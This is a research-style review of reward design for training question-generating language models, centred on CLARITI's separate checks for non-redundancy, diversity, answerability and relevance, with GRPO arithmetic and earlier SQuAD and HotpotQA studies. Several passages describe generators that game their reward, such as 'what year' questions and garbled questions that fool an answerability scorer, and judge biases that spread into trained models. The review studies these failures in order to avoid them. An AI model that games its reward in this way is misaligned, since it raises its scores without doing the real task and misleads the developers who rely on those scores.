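# Rewarding Generated Questions with Separate Checks for Non-Redundancy, Diversity, Answerability and Relevance

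## Why reward a generated question in separate parts?

In question generation, a language model writes questions for a person, a document or another model to answer. Developers can train a model to do this by reinforcement learning. The model writes some questions, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. The choice of reward therefore affects what kind of questions the model learns to write. Developers can base the reward on one overall judgment, on the final result of the task the questions serve, or on several narrow checks, each of a single property, such as whether the person asked could possibly know the answer.

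Models learn to ask questions in different settings. *Generating Reading Comprehension Exercises with Large Language Models for Educational Applications* (2025) describes a system that writes questions on a passage for teachers, using one reward model trained to score both relevance and fluency. For fact-checking, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, trained a model to break a claim into sub-questions and answer each from a document. In self-play, one model writes training problems and another tries to solve them. *CompassPlay* (2026), for example, rewards the first model according to how closely a problem's effect on the solver's parameters aligns with that of a set of reference problems.

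Assistants also ask clarifying questions when a user's request leaves something out, but models have been bad at this. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested four leading models of early 2026 on programming and database tasks from which annotators had removed or obscured key facts. The models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three tries when given full information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves when to ask.

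CLARITI is the central example of a reward in separate parts. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained this 8-billion-parameter model to read an incomplete software bug report and write a short set of clarifying questions before a separate coding agent starts the repair. Its reward has four parts, for non-redundancy, diversity, answerability and relevance. The trained model helped the agent about as much as GPT-5 did, with 41% fewer questions.

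### From a score to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that its parameters determine, so it usually produces different outputs when run twice on the same input. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The model being trained, called the generator or policy, produces several outputs for one input. Each output is called a rollout, and here it is usually a set of questions. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in higher-reward rollouts more probable and those in lower-reward rollouts less probable, and the process repeats with the updated generator.

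During reinforcement learning, nobody gives the generator a correct answer, so it has to produce some decent questions by chance before there is anything to reinforce. This is one reason to train it by imitation first. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI on 3,000 example pairs, then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 other bug reports.

A reward of 0.6 means little by itself. It may be excellent for a hard bug report and poor for an easy one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, deals with this by training a second model, typically about as large as the generator, to predict what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model and compares each rollout with the others sampled for the same input. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout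 i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the generator writes four question sets about one bug report, and they earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Each advantage's sign sets the direction of the update, and its size sets the strength. Some variants, including Dr.GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2, skip the division (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *GDPO*). Without it, the advantages would be −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. CLARITI's training drew eight rollouts per bug report and used the group mean as its baseline. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the generator and penalizes it for drifting too far from a frozen reference copy.

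In GRPO, if every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. In the basic version, all tokens in a rollout also share one advantage, so if a rollout contains one excellent question and three useless ones, training raises or lowers the probability of all four together.

### Four questions about one bug

An invented bug report, with questions adapted from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, illustrates the four properties. The generator can read only a partial version of the report, called the visible context, which states that CSV export fails with exit code 1. (An exit code is the number a program returns when it stops, and anything other than zero normally signals failure.) The complete report also contains a stack trace, which lists the function calls that were under way when the program failed. The checks have access to the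 complete report, which serves as the answer source and represents what the person who filed the bug could supply.

| | Question | Answer in the visible report? | Answer in the complete report? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | What exit code does the export return? | Yes | Yes | Redundant |
| Q2 | Can you share the stack trace? | No | Yes | Useful |
| Q3 | What is the internal state of the cache manager? | No | No | Unanswerable |
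| Q4 | Can you provide more details? | Nothing specific to look for | Nothing specific to look for | Generic |

*Non-redundancy* means that the answer is not already in the visible context. Q1 fails, because the report has just given the exit code.

*Diversity* means that a question differs from the others in its set and from questions asked about other inputs. Q4 fails this check because it would fit any bug report. A reworded second request for the stack trace would also fail.

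A question is *answerable* if the answer source contains an answer to it. Q3 fails this check because someone who clicks "Export" and gets an error can't see the cache manager's internals.

*Relevance* means that the answer would help with the task, which here is fixing the export. Q2 clearly passes, because a stack trace shows where in the code the error occurred. If the complete report mentioned which colleague first noticed the bug, a question about that colleague would be new, specific and answerable, but the answer wouldn't help anyone fix the code.

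A question can have one of these properties and lack another. Q1 is answerable because the complete report contains the exit code, but the generator already has that information. Q3 might be highly relevant, but the user can't answer it. Suppose one generator asks Q1 and Q2, and another asks Q2 and Q3. Half the questions in each set are useful, so a single quality score might well give both sets 0.5. A developer couldn't tell from those scores which generator is asking for information it already has and which is asking for things the user has never seen, though the two faults need opposite corrections.

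### The trouble with rewarding the outcome

Vijayvargiya and colleagues considered rewarding questions based on whether the bug gets fixed, but rejected this as "computationally intractable". Their coding agent takes up to 30 steps per bug, each involving thousands of tokens, and every sampled question set would need its own run. With eight sets per report, the agent would take up to 240 steps per report and 240,000 for one pass through the 1,000 training reports. CLARITI's four checks instead need at most six calls to a judge model per question set.

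"Intractable" is too strong, though, because outcomes can be rewarded given enough compute and a simpler training task that resembles the real one. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, which Neubig also co-wrote, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a software agent for every rollout, in groups of eight, with a 36-billion-parameter model. To reduce the compute needed, they trained the agent only to find the functions that needed changing, not to change them. The skill partly carried over to full repair tasks. On 100 of these with vague prompts, the success rate rose from 0.29 to about 0.36.

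The other problem, which money would not solve, is that a success or failure carries little information about the questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested their agent on 700 bug reports without clarification. It solved 43.8% from the complete text and 23.7% from the incomplete versions. The agent would therefore still fail more often than not after a question set that recovered everything missing, and would succeed nearly a quarter of the time after a worthless one. Running the agent repeatedly for each question set would average out some of this noise, but it would multiply a cost that is already high. Even then, a reliable success rate for a set containing Q1 to Q4 would not show that only Q2 had helped.

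Sun and colleagues compared a reward for task success alone with a three-part reward that also scored the user's effort and adherence to the user's stated preferences. On the function-finding task, the two did about equally well at the task itself, 56.8 against 56.3. But the share of sessions that required little effort from the user fell from 43.7% before training to 42.5% under the task-only reward, while it rose to 75.6% under the three-part reward. Adherence to preferences fell by more than 11 points under the task-only reward. On a web research task, however, the low-effort share rose by two points with no reward for it. Still, when Sun and colleagues removed only the reward for low user effort, the model asked more and more questions of Q3's type, which the user could not answer or would have had to research.

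Another way to avoid agent runs is to have a judge, meaning a language model that decides whether an output meets a stated criterion, grade the questions directly. *SpeakRL* (2025) used a judge's ratings of clarifying questions as a reward, and the trained model's success rate was 80% higher than the base model's, so the approach has some promise. But a judge may not distinguish good questions from bad ones if its criterion is too broad. When Roy Dipta and colleagues asked a judge how relevant each sub-question was to a claim, it gave about 0.9 to almost every one, including questions only loosely related to the claim. GRPO then amplifies the small differences between scores because it divides by their standard deviation. Rewards of 0.89, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 become advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so random noise in the judge's scores affects the generator as much as a real difference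 in quality would.

A single reward can work better than separate ones when developers know exactly what is missing. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, split detailed image descriptions into separate details, each with a yes/no check, and hid some of them. Their 8-billion-parameter assistant questioned a simulated user and then wrote its own description of the image. The reward was the share of hidden details that this description included. Redundant or unanswerable questions need no separate penalty under this scheme, because they recover no details and use up the simulated user's patience. In a study with 76 people, the trained assistant helped them match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions. This is probably the best case for a single reward. It depends on a specification that divides neatly into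 details and on those details being what the user wants. Those conditions suit a picture better than a bug, where a recovered fact may not help with the repair.

Splitting the reward gives the judge a smaller task in each check, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues expect it to do more reliably. Developers can also track the four scores separately during training and see which one is lagging. They can choose how to combine the scores, whether by a weighted sum, a product or a pass/fail gate, and that choice changes which flawed questions can still earn a high reward. The generator never receives four separate corrections, however, because CLARITI merges the scores into one number before GRPO computes any advantage.

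### What "verifiable" covers

Researchers call a reward verifiable when a procedure can check it against something outside the model's own opinion. These checks vary in certainty, and some are exact. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a generated optimization problem counts as valid only if solver software can parse it, finds it feasible and bounded, and solves it to optimality. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses a stricter check, formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets its specification, to check solutions to self-generated programming problems. But a valid problem can still be useless. In the optimization experiments, a plain valid/invalid reward for the problem-writer did worse than a graded one that also accounted for a problem's structure.

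Comparisons of embeddings are less certain. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the check measures the distance between them. Roy Dipta and colleagues use this for diversity among sub-questions, alongside exact rules for format, number of questions and correct verdict. The measurement is consistent and takes little compute, but closeness is only a proxy for redundancy. "What exit code does the export return?" and "What exit code does the import return?" would probably have nearly identical embeddings, although their answers could differ.

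Judges can handle criteria that no rule expresses, but they can be wrong. Developers reduce this risk by giving the judge something definite to compare against. Trinh and colleagues keep a register of every gap that annotators put into a task, so their judge only has to decide whether a question targets one of the entries. The four CLARITI checks similarly use the visible and complete reports for comparison, but they all still rely on a judge. That judge is Qwen3-32B during training and GPT-5 during the later evaluation, so the trained model is not evaluated by the same judge that rewarded it. A mistake that the judge makes consistently during training becomes part of the reward. If the judge regularly treated requests for "more details" as specific, Q4 would earn as much as Q2, and training would produce more of both. Raising the measured reward in this way without improving the questions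 is known as reward hacking.

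## What happened when question generators were rewarded for a single property?

Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups trained question generators by reinforcement learning and then asked people to rate the results. The generators were small networks that wrote one question about a Wikipedia passage, and current language models write far better questions. But the groups encountered most of the ways a reward for questions can fail, and they disagreed about whether rewarding answerability helps.

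Most of these studies used SQuAD, a collection of about 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages. The answer to each question is a stretch of text in the passage. Researchers first trained the generator to imitate the human questions, then fine-tuned it with a reward. They usually kept some imitation training during fine-tuning so that the output stayed readable.

### From word overlap to properties of the question

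Early rewards measured how closely a generated question matched one a person had written. BLEU counts the short word sequences they share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. Kumar, Ramakrishnan and Li (2018), in *A Framework for Automatic Question Generation from Text using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained generators on both scores and pointed out the main flaw. "Who is the widow of Ray Croc?" and "Ray Croc was married to whom?" ask nearly the same thing, but if one is the reference, the other scores very low. A poor question can also score well. Zhu and Hauff (2021), in *Evaluating BERT-based Rewards for Question Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of one that asks whether the Treaty of Versailles was subject to the Treaty of Versailles. It scores 53 out of 100 on BLEU because it repeats the right phrase.

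Nema and Khapra (2018), in *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems*, found that overlap scores do not always match people's judgments of whether a question is answerable. That gave researchers a reason to reward the desired property directly. Kumar and colleagues added two such rewards to BLEU, one for sharing wording with the source sentence and one for leading a question-answering model to the intended answer. Three judges looked at questions on 100 sentences, and the share they considered relevant rose from 41.5% to 78.3%. BLEU barely reflected this improvement, rising only from 14.5 to 15.0.

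### Higher rewards, worse questions

Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, tested whether rewards of this kind reflect question quality. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a language model. They measured answerability by giving each generated question to a question-answering model and comparing its answer with the known one. They also tried a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a person or the generator wrote a question.

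Training a generator on a single reward generally raised the score for that property. With the answerability reward alone, the question-answering model's score rose by 3.9 points, but perplexity worsened by 226. On a passage about the founders of the United Methodist Church, this generator produced "who in anglicans ?". The word "anglicans" is next to the answer in the passage, which was apparently enough for the question-answering model to find it. When Hosking and Riedel rewarded a generator only for fluency, it repeated one common phrase over and over.

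Rewarding both properties together did not correct the flaws in either check. Answerability and perplexity both improved, but human raters scored the questions lower after the reward training than before it. On a five-point scale, fluency fell from 3.34 to 3.05 and relevance from 3.12 to 2.75.

The automatic scores were still somewhat useful. The answerability score had a correlation of 0.44 with human ratings of relevance, and the fluency score had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings of fluency. Questions with very low scores were usually bad, but a high score didn't guarantee quality. Hosking and Riedel therefore suggested generating many questions and using the scores to rerank or filter them. The generator would then not be trained on the scores, so it couldn't learn to exploit them.

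Zhang and Bansal (2019), in *Addressing Semantic Drift in Question Generation for Semi-Supervised Question Answering*, kept the answerability reward but added two safeguards, warning that a generator can "cheat" by copying words in or near the answer. They mixed in more imitation training whenever they used the answerability reward, and they alternated it with a reward for paraphrasing the human question. In 300 comparisons, raters preferred the resulting generator's questions 160 times and the untuned generator's 131 times, with nine ties. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the safeguards may only have kept the answerability reward from making the questions worse.

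### The difference reward

All of these generators wrote questions whose answers were already in front of them. That suits a reading test but is useless for finding anything out. Scialom and Staiano (2019), in *Ask to Learn*, wanted questions that a sentence raises but does not answer. They also offered their reward as a reply to Hosking and Riedel, on the idea that a balanced reward would be harder to exploit:

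$$r = QA_{\text{context}} - QA_{\text{source}}$$

Each term is a question-answering model's confidence in its own best answer. The model searches the surrounding paragraph for the first term and only the source sentence, which was the generator's input, for the second. The source sentence is the visible context and the paragraph is the answer source, so the two terms form an early joint test of answerability and non-redundancy.

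The sentence "Tesla was the fourth of five children" comes from a paragraph that goes on to name his brother Dane. A question about the brother's name might get a confidence of 0.9 from the paragraph and 0.2 from the sentence, for a reward of 0.7. A question about the number of children might get 0.9 from both, for a reward of zero. A question that neither text answers might get 0.1 from both, also for a reward of zero. The subtraction therefore penalizes both redundant and unanswerable questions.

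Scialom and Staiano describe the paragraph as lacking the sentence that answers the human-written question. In this example, that definition could exclude the sentence that introduces Dane, which fits poorly with a reward for finding answers in the paragraph.

On data derived from SQuAD, the reward worked as intended. The question-answering model's confidence fell from 57.9 to 55.9 when it answered from the source sentence and rose from 52.1 to 56.0 when it answered from the paragraph. On QuAC, a set of dialogues in which a student questions a teacher about a Wikipedia article, both figures rose, but the difference between them shrank from 8.6 to 6.6, so the trained question generator scored worse on the reward when given new inputs. Scialom and Staiano suspect that the cause was the question-answering model, which had been trained only on answerable questions and so had little basis for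 low confidence when the text contained no answer.

Three people rated 50 samples from the SQuAD data on a five-point scale, and their ratings showed little change. Relevance rose from 2.54 to 2.65 and soundness fell from 3.21 to 3.09, while human-written questions scored 3.91 and 4.49 respectively. The reward also did not include diversity. On QuAC, one of the most frequent outputs was "Are there any other interesting aspects about this article?", which would fit any input, like Q4 in the bug example.

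### Does rewarding answerability help or hurt?

In *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020) rewarded fluency, relevance and answerability separately and then together. "Relevance" here means fit with the document, not usefulness for a later task. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several pieces of information. Their fluency reward was again based on perplexity. For relevance, they trained a classifier to tell real questions from altered ones, such as questions about another document or with a wrong name swapped in. For answerability, they used a question-answering model's confidence in its most likely answer.

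The relevance reward helped on all three properties. Fluency rose from 3.98 to 4.24 out of five, and the share of unreadable questions fell from 11.8% to 4.4%. With the answerability reward, however, the share of questions that raters judged answerable fell from 0.67 to 0.46. The generator had learned a spurious cue. Many HotpotQA questions ask about dates, so the question-answering model tended to assign high confidence to anything containing "what year". Such questions rose from 11.2% to 45.0% of the output. One that earned a high answerability reward asked in what year "The Worst Journey", part of a book title, was born. With all three rewards together, the answerable share was 0.53, still below the original 0.67.

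BLEU rose in every one of these runs, partly because the untuned generator wrote overlong questions and the rewards shortened them.

A year later, Zhu and Hauff seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared nine rewards in one framework on SQuAD and had three computer science students rate questions on 100 passages. They found that rewarding answerability was the most effective. Their baseline and the earlier study's happened to have the same answerability rating, 0.67.

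| Reward used in training | HotpotQA (2020) | SQuAD (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Fluency | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Relevance to the document | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Answerability, any answer | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Answerability, known answer | not tested | 0.72 |

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for two rewards. A question-answering model of this type gives every word in the passage a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end. Xie and colleagues' reward is based on the most confident pair, wherever it falls:

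$$c_{\text{any}} = \max_{i \le j} \sqrt{P_{\text{start}}(i)\,P_{\text{end}}(j)}$$

The winning reward in Zhu and Hauff's comparison uses the probabilities at the known answer, which begins at word s and ends at word e:

$$c_{\text{known}} = P_{\text{start}}(s)\,P_{\text{end}}(e)$$

Suppose the passage gives a book's author and its year of publication, and the intended answer is the author. Given a garbled "what year" question, the question-answering model could assign a probability of 0.9 to the year as both the start and the end of the answer. The question would then score 0.9 under the any-answer formula and almost nothing under the known-answer one. Zhu and Hauff also tested the any-answer formula and found that it did not help. Across their questions, the two answerability scores were almost uncorrelated, at 0.01. The studies agree that rewarding confidence in any answer doesn't improve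 questions, but they differ on how much damage it does.

The datasets and models probably explain some of that difference. SQuAD questions are easier than HotpotQA questions, and Zhu and Hauff's question-answering model got exactly the right answer to 80% of them, against 71% for Xie and colleagues' model on HotpotQA. Xie and colleagues also rescaled their reward to −log(1 − c), ignoring a tiny constant. This doubles the reward when confidence c rises from 0.9 to 0.99, so training strongly favors a question type that reliably produces very high confidence.

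The human evaluations also differed. Zhu and Hauff's raters saw the intended answer when judging answerability, which favors a reward built on that answer. The gain was also small, at 0.05, or about five questions in 100. The evidence that a bad answerability reward does harm is stronger than the evidence that a good one helps.

Having a known answer does not guarantee a good question, since Hosking and Riedel had one and still got "who in anglicans ?". It also does not explain why rewarding relevance helped on HotpotQA and hurt on SQuAD. A reward may help most when it targets a fault the generator has. Xie and colleagues' generator often named people and places that were not in the document, and their relevance classifier had learned to catch that error.

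Automatic scores could not have settled any of this, because in both studies BLEU rose under rewards that people thought made the questions worse. Xie and colleagues sensibly advised first checking how well a reward correlates with human judgment, but that correlation is a weak guide to which reward will work best. In Zhu and Hauff's data, the any-answer score had the highest correlation with human ratings of answerability, at only 0.11. The known-answer score's correlation was 0.03, yet using it as the reward produced the better generator.

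### What language-model judges changed

Clarifying questions have no single known answer. A good question about a bug could recover the stack trace, the software version or the steps that trigger the failure. CLARITI's answerability check accepts any answer in the complete report, so it is closer in form to the reward that failed in 2020 than to the one that performed best in 2021. The main difference is the type of model that does the checking, since language-model judges have largely replaced fixed question-answering models.

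The change began with evaluation, when *Automatic Answerability Evaluation for Question Generation* (2023) prompted a language model to decide whether questions were answerable. Its ranking of several generators matched the human ranking exactly. Scoring individual questions was harder. In a test on 450 questions in *QGEval* (2024), GPT-4's scores matched people's answerability ratings better than a metric based on a question-answering model did, but the correlation was still below 0.4. GPT-4 is long outdated, so current models probably do better.

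Judges address the failures caused by poor reading. The older models in these experiments picked out a stretch of text for any input, even a garbled one, and researchers had to use confidence as a proxy for answerability. A judge can label a question as nonsensical or unanswerable from the text, and it can combine facts from different places. The answerability check seems to have helped CLARITI, since the coding agent fixed far fewer bugs when Vijayvargiya and colleagues left the check out of training.

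Judges don't remove the "what year" problem, in which a scorer's bias about a kind of question becomes the generator's habit. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs, with models that answered factual questions or said "I don't know". When a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorized it for that question and the error hardly spread, but errors about a whole category did spread. One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On new questions, the model trained with that judge refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. Preferences about form also spread. In all eight runs with a scorer that favored long answers, the model gave long answers to new questions.

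Those models were answering questions rather than generating them, but a preference for "what year" is also a preference about form, so the same thing could well happen to a question generator. Adding more judges may not help. With a majority vote of five judges, two models still lost 85% and 95% of their correct answers about the capitals of former states, because the judges shared the same bias. Overall accuracy and the overall share of questions refused looked normal throughout. A developer comparing a judge with human ratings would therefore need to do so separately for each kind of question, since one overall agreement figure could hide such a bias.

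## How can a checker tell whether a question is redundant or answerable?

A redundancy check searches the visible context for the answer to a question, and an answerability check searches the answer source. A developer who has both texts can therefore sort questions by two yes/no results.

| Answer in the visible context? | Answer in the answer source? | Result | Bug example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Redundant | Q1, the exit code |
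| No | Yes | Target | Q2, the stack trace |
| No | No | Unanswerable | Q3, the cache manager's internal state |
| Yes | No | Should not occur | None |

Q4, "Can you provide more details?", needs its own rule. Anything in the complete report that is missing from the visible one would count as "more details", so a judge that takes the question literally could put Q4 in the target row. CLARITI prompts the judge to treat generic questions as unanswerable.

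The last row should be empty because the visible report is meant to be the complete report with parts removed. But a language model writes the visible version and can add details. In one example from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, about the astronomy library Astropy, GPT-5's shortened report mentions effects on type checks that the original does not. A question about those effects would fail both checks, which does little harm because the generator could already see the answer.

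### How CLARITI runs the two checks

During training, the judge makes two calls for each check, one to answer the questions and one to review the answers. Vijayvargiya and colleagues chose this design for reliability.

To check for redundancy, the judge tries to answer each question using only the visible report, and replies "I don't know" if it can't. In the review call, it decides whether each question it answered was redundant or asked for a detail the report still lacks. Suppose the visible report mentions Python 3 and the generator asks for the exact Python version. The judge may answer "Python 3", but the user could still supply "3.11.4", so the review should find the question non-redundant.

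To check answerability, the judge repeats the exercise with the complete report and has a third possible reply, "Generic question". The review call then counts the questions that received actual answers. The prompt is worded as a test of whether the person who filed the report could answer, but the judge has to decide based on whether the report contains the information.

Each check produces a share of the question set:

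$$r_{\text{non-redundancy}} = 1 - \frac{\text{redundant questions}}{\text{total questions}}$$

$$r_{\text{answerability}} = \frac{\text{answerable questions}}{\text{total questions}}$$

A set containing Q1 to Q4 has one redundant question, Q1, so its non-redundancy score is 0.75. Its answerability score is 0.5. Q1 counts as answerable along with Q2, because every fact in the visible report should also be in the complete one. A generator rewarded only for answerability could therefore get a perfect score by asking only about facts in the visible report. To prevent this, CLARITI checks redundancy first and withholds the later rewards from sets that do badly on it.

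If every redundant question is answerable from the complete report, the share of useful questions, those in the target row, is the answerable share minus the redundant share, here 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. This is a yes/no version of the difference reward that Scialom and Staiano used in 2019. CLARITI instead adds its scores, but the sum of its non-redundancy and answerability scores equals 1 plus the target share, so it ranks question sets in the same order. The sum also treats a redundant question and an unanswerable one as equally bad. Replacing Q3 with another question like Q1 would leave it unchanged, unless the set then had too many redundant questions to pass.

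Both scores are proportions, so one good question scores as high as five good questions. Adding questions raises a score only if the new ones are better than the average of the set.

### How people phrase questions that a report can answer

Before training CLARITI, Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied what answerable questions have in common. They had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write clarifying questions about 500 incomplete bug reports. GPT-5 then compared each question with the incomplete and complete versions of the report and labeled it answerable, unanswerable or redundant.

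The researchers set the redundant questions aside and used an automated method to compare the other two groups. The method proposes characteristics in words, such as "requests exact error text", and scores how well each one fits the questions. The researchers collected 60 characteristics that were more typical of answerable questions and grouped them into four patterns.

| Pattern | Answerable example | Unanswerable example | Median effect size |
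|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for concrete evidence | Share the stack trace | What is the middleware execution order? | 0.111 |
| Ask for something the user can do or observe | Run pytest -v and share output | What would happen if you refactored? | 0.093 |
| Ask for precise values | Which Python version? | What is the optimal version? | 0.081 |
| Ask for the smallest useful piece | Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this | Describe your entire architecture | 0.072 |

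The effect size is the difference between the two groups' scores for a characteristic. If those scores were percentages, 0.111 would mean that a characteristic appeared in, say, 51% of answerable questions and 40% of unanswerable ones. The patterns are therefore too weak to sort individual questions by their wording. The largest effect was 0.191, for requests for evidence that a user can copy and paste, such as stack traces, logs or short pieces of code. The paper describes all 60 differences as statistically significant, but nine have no significance mark in its full listing, seven of them from the analysis of GPT-5 nano alone.

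CLARITI's judge only looks for answers in the complete report. The reward does not score these patterns, so the generator has to learn which phrasings tend to succeed.

The study also found that as the number of questions grew, the coding agent's success leveled off and the share of answerable questions fell. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that extra questions add irrelevant or unusable material to the agent's input, which offsets any information gained. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because models may ask more questions when a report is missing more, and those bugs would be harder to fix anyway. Extra questions take up the user's time under either explanation.

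### When the answer is supposed to be in view

Redundancy has a different meaning in claim checking. Roy Dipta and colleagues trained a model that receives the evidence document both when it writes its sub-questions and when it answers them. Because the visible context and the answer source are the same text, the target row of the table is empty, and CLARITI's redundancy check would reject every usable question.

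Their judge instead receives the document and a question, and scores the question 1 if the document alone fully answers it and 0 otherwise. To find redundant questions, they have the judge predict the verdict on the claim from all the answers, then again with one answer removed. If both predictions are correct, the question whose answer was removed is redundant.

For example, the claim that George Orwell, who was born in India, won the Nobel Prize is false. One sub-question is about his birthplace and another is about the prize. The answer about the prize is enough to refute the claim, so the birthplace question is redundant in the sense that the verdict doesn't need it, although it is answerable and repeats nothing. It still gets partial credit, which seems sensible because readers of the fact-check may want to see both parts covered.

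The two uses of "redundant" therefore require different inputs. A check for clarification questions needs the text that the generator saw, while a check for claim-checking questions needs the other answers and the correct verdict. Using either check in the other setting would reward the wrong thing, even if the judge made no mistakes.

### A document in place of a person

Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that a real user may be able to supply more or less than the complete report contains.

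Users can often supply more than a report contains, because it records only what its writer thought to include. In one of the paper's examples, about the plotting library Matplotlib, GPT-5 nano asked whether the bug also occurred with other backends, the components that draw the figure. GPT-5 asked for the output of two function calls that return the plot's vertical limits. The judge labeled both questions unanswerable, but a user with the program open could probably answer either within minutes by changing a setting or typing a line of code.

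The label "unanswerable" therefore covers both questions whose answer the user cannot know, such as Q3, and questions whose answer nobody has written down yet. The paper gives "Run pytest -v and share output", a request to run a program's tests and copy the results, as an example of a question that users can answer. But a fixed report contains the answer only if the writer had already run the command and pasted in the output. The reward may thus discourage some of the diagnostic requests that the study of phrasing recommends, which developers often use to track down bugs.

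In other cases the report contains more than a typical user knows. The Astropy report, whose writer clearly knew the library well, proposes a specific code change, to be made in a later release after a warning to users. Someone who files a vague report may have left out such details because they didn't know them. The check would then reward questions about the intended fix that this person can't answer.

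People also don't always cooperate, and CLARITI's checks don't account for a user who skips a question or answers only half of it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information up front, behaved more uniformly and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also concluded that simulated users are unreliable proxies for people. Both papers used customer-service-style tasks, so the gap between simulated and real users may be larger or smaller for bug reports.

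CLARITI's evaluation cannot reveal these problems, because its simulated user also answers from the complete report. A question about Matplotlib backends would get no reward in training and recover no information in the test, even if it would have solved the bug in real life. Using a different judge for evaluation does not help, since both judges rely on the same report. It would help to give the simulated user a working copy of the software and let it run commands. The coding agent already works in such an environment, so this looks feasible, though it would make each answer slower and more expensive. Testing with real users would still be necessary to find out what they know and how much effort they will make.

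### How often do judges get it wrong?

The judge can misread even a perfect answer source. It can supply an answer that the text doesn't support, or decline to answer when the text contains one. The effect of each error depends on the check.

| Judge's error | Effect in the redundancy check | Effect in the answerability check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without support in the text | Penalizes a useful question such as Q2 | Rewards an unanswerable question such as Q3 |
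| Declines although the answer is there | Lets a redundant question such as Q1 pass | Penalizes a useful question such as Q2 |

Some errors cancel out. If the judge invents the same answer to Q3 from both reports, Q3 loses credit for non-redundancy but gains it for answerability, so the sum stays the same. Errors that affect only one text do more damage. If the judge invents an answer to Q3 only from the longer, more detailed complete report, Q3 would get as much credit from these two checks as Q2.

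Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that their judge may disagree with people but give no error rate for it. Perhaps the closest evidence comes from Sinha and McDonald (2026), *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, which tested 13 models on 614 questions that physicians had written before seeing the radiology report. As with clarifying questions, some had no answer in the text. The models had to quote the answer or mark the question unanswerable, a task that closely resembles the first call in CLARITI's checks. The models answered between 11.7% and 26.0% of the unanswerable questions and declined to answer between 5.7% and 20.2% of the answerable ones.

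Claude Opus 5, one of the stronger models in the test, answered 16.2% of the unanswerable questions and declined 5.7% of the answerable ones. If a judge with those error rates checked 100 clarifying questions, 40 of them answerable, it would approve about 38 of the 40 and about 10 of the other 60. Roughly one in five approved questions would then be unanswerable. That is accurate enough to guide training if the errors are scattered, but not if they are concentrated in a recognizable type of question, as happened with "what year".

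Weaker judges may be much worse at recognizing unanswerable questions. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested models on a newer version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions written to look answerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 8.5–11.3% of these. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered 29–51% unless the researchers had trained them on the task. Developers often use open-weight models as judges during training, as CLARITI does with Qwen3-32B, because training requires so many judgments.

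Neither test included Qwen3-32B, and the indirect evidence about it is mixed. In *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an older model of the same size, Qwen2.5-32B, gave an "I don't know" response to only 23.7% of unanswerable questions, compared with 79.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. That test measured conversational replies, so a prompt written for judging might get better results. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-32B's judgments matched human labels 92.67% of the time, but it was given a reference answer and only had to decide whether another answer was correct, which is easier than deciding whether a text contains an answer.

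### Can a second look catch the errors?

The review call could in principle catch an invented answer, since the judge's input includes the report again. But in the answerability check, the judge's instructions are to count questions with "actual answers", not to verify those answers.

Verification by a second model might not help much. Sekharan and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the answers that Claude and Gemini had supplied to questions labeled unanswerable. It accepted over 90% of the answers as supported by the passage. Either most of those questions were answerable despite their labels, or GPT-6 Luna was too lenient.

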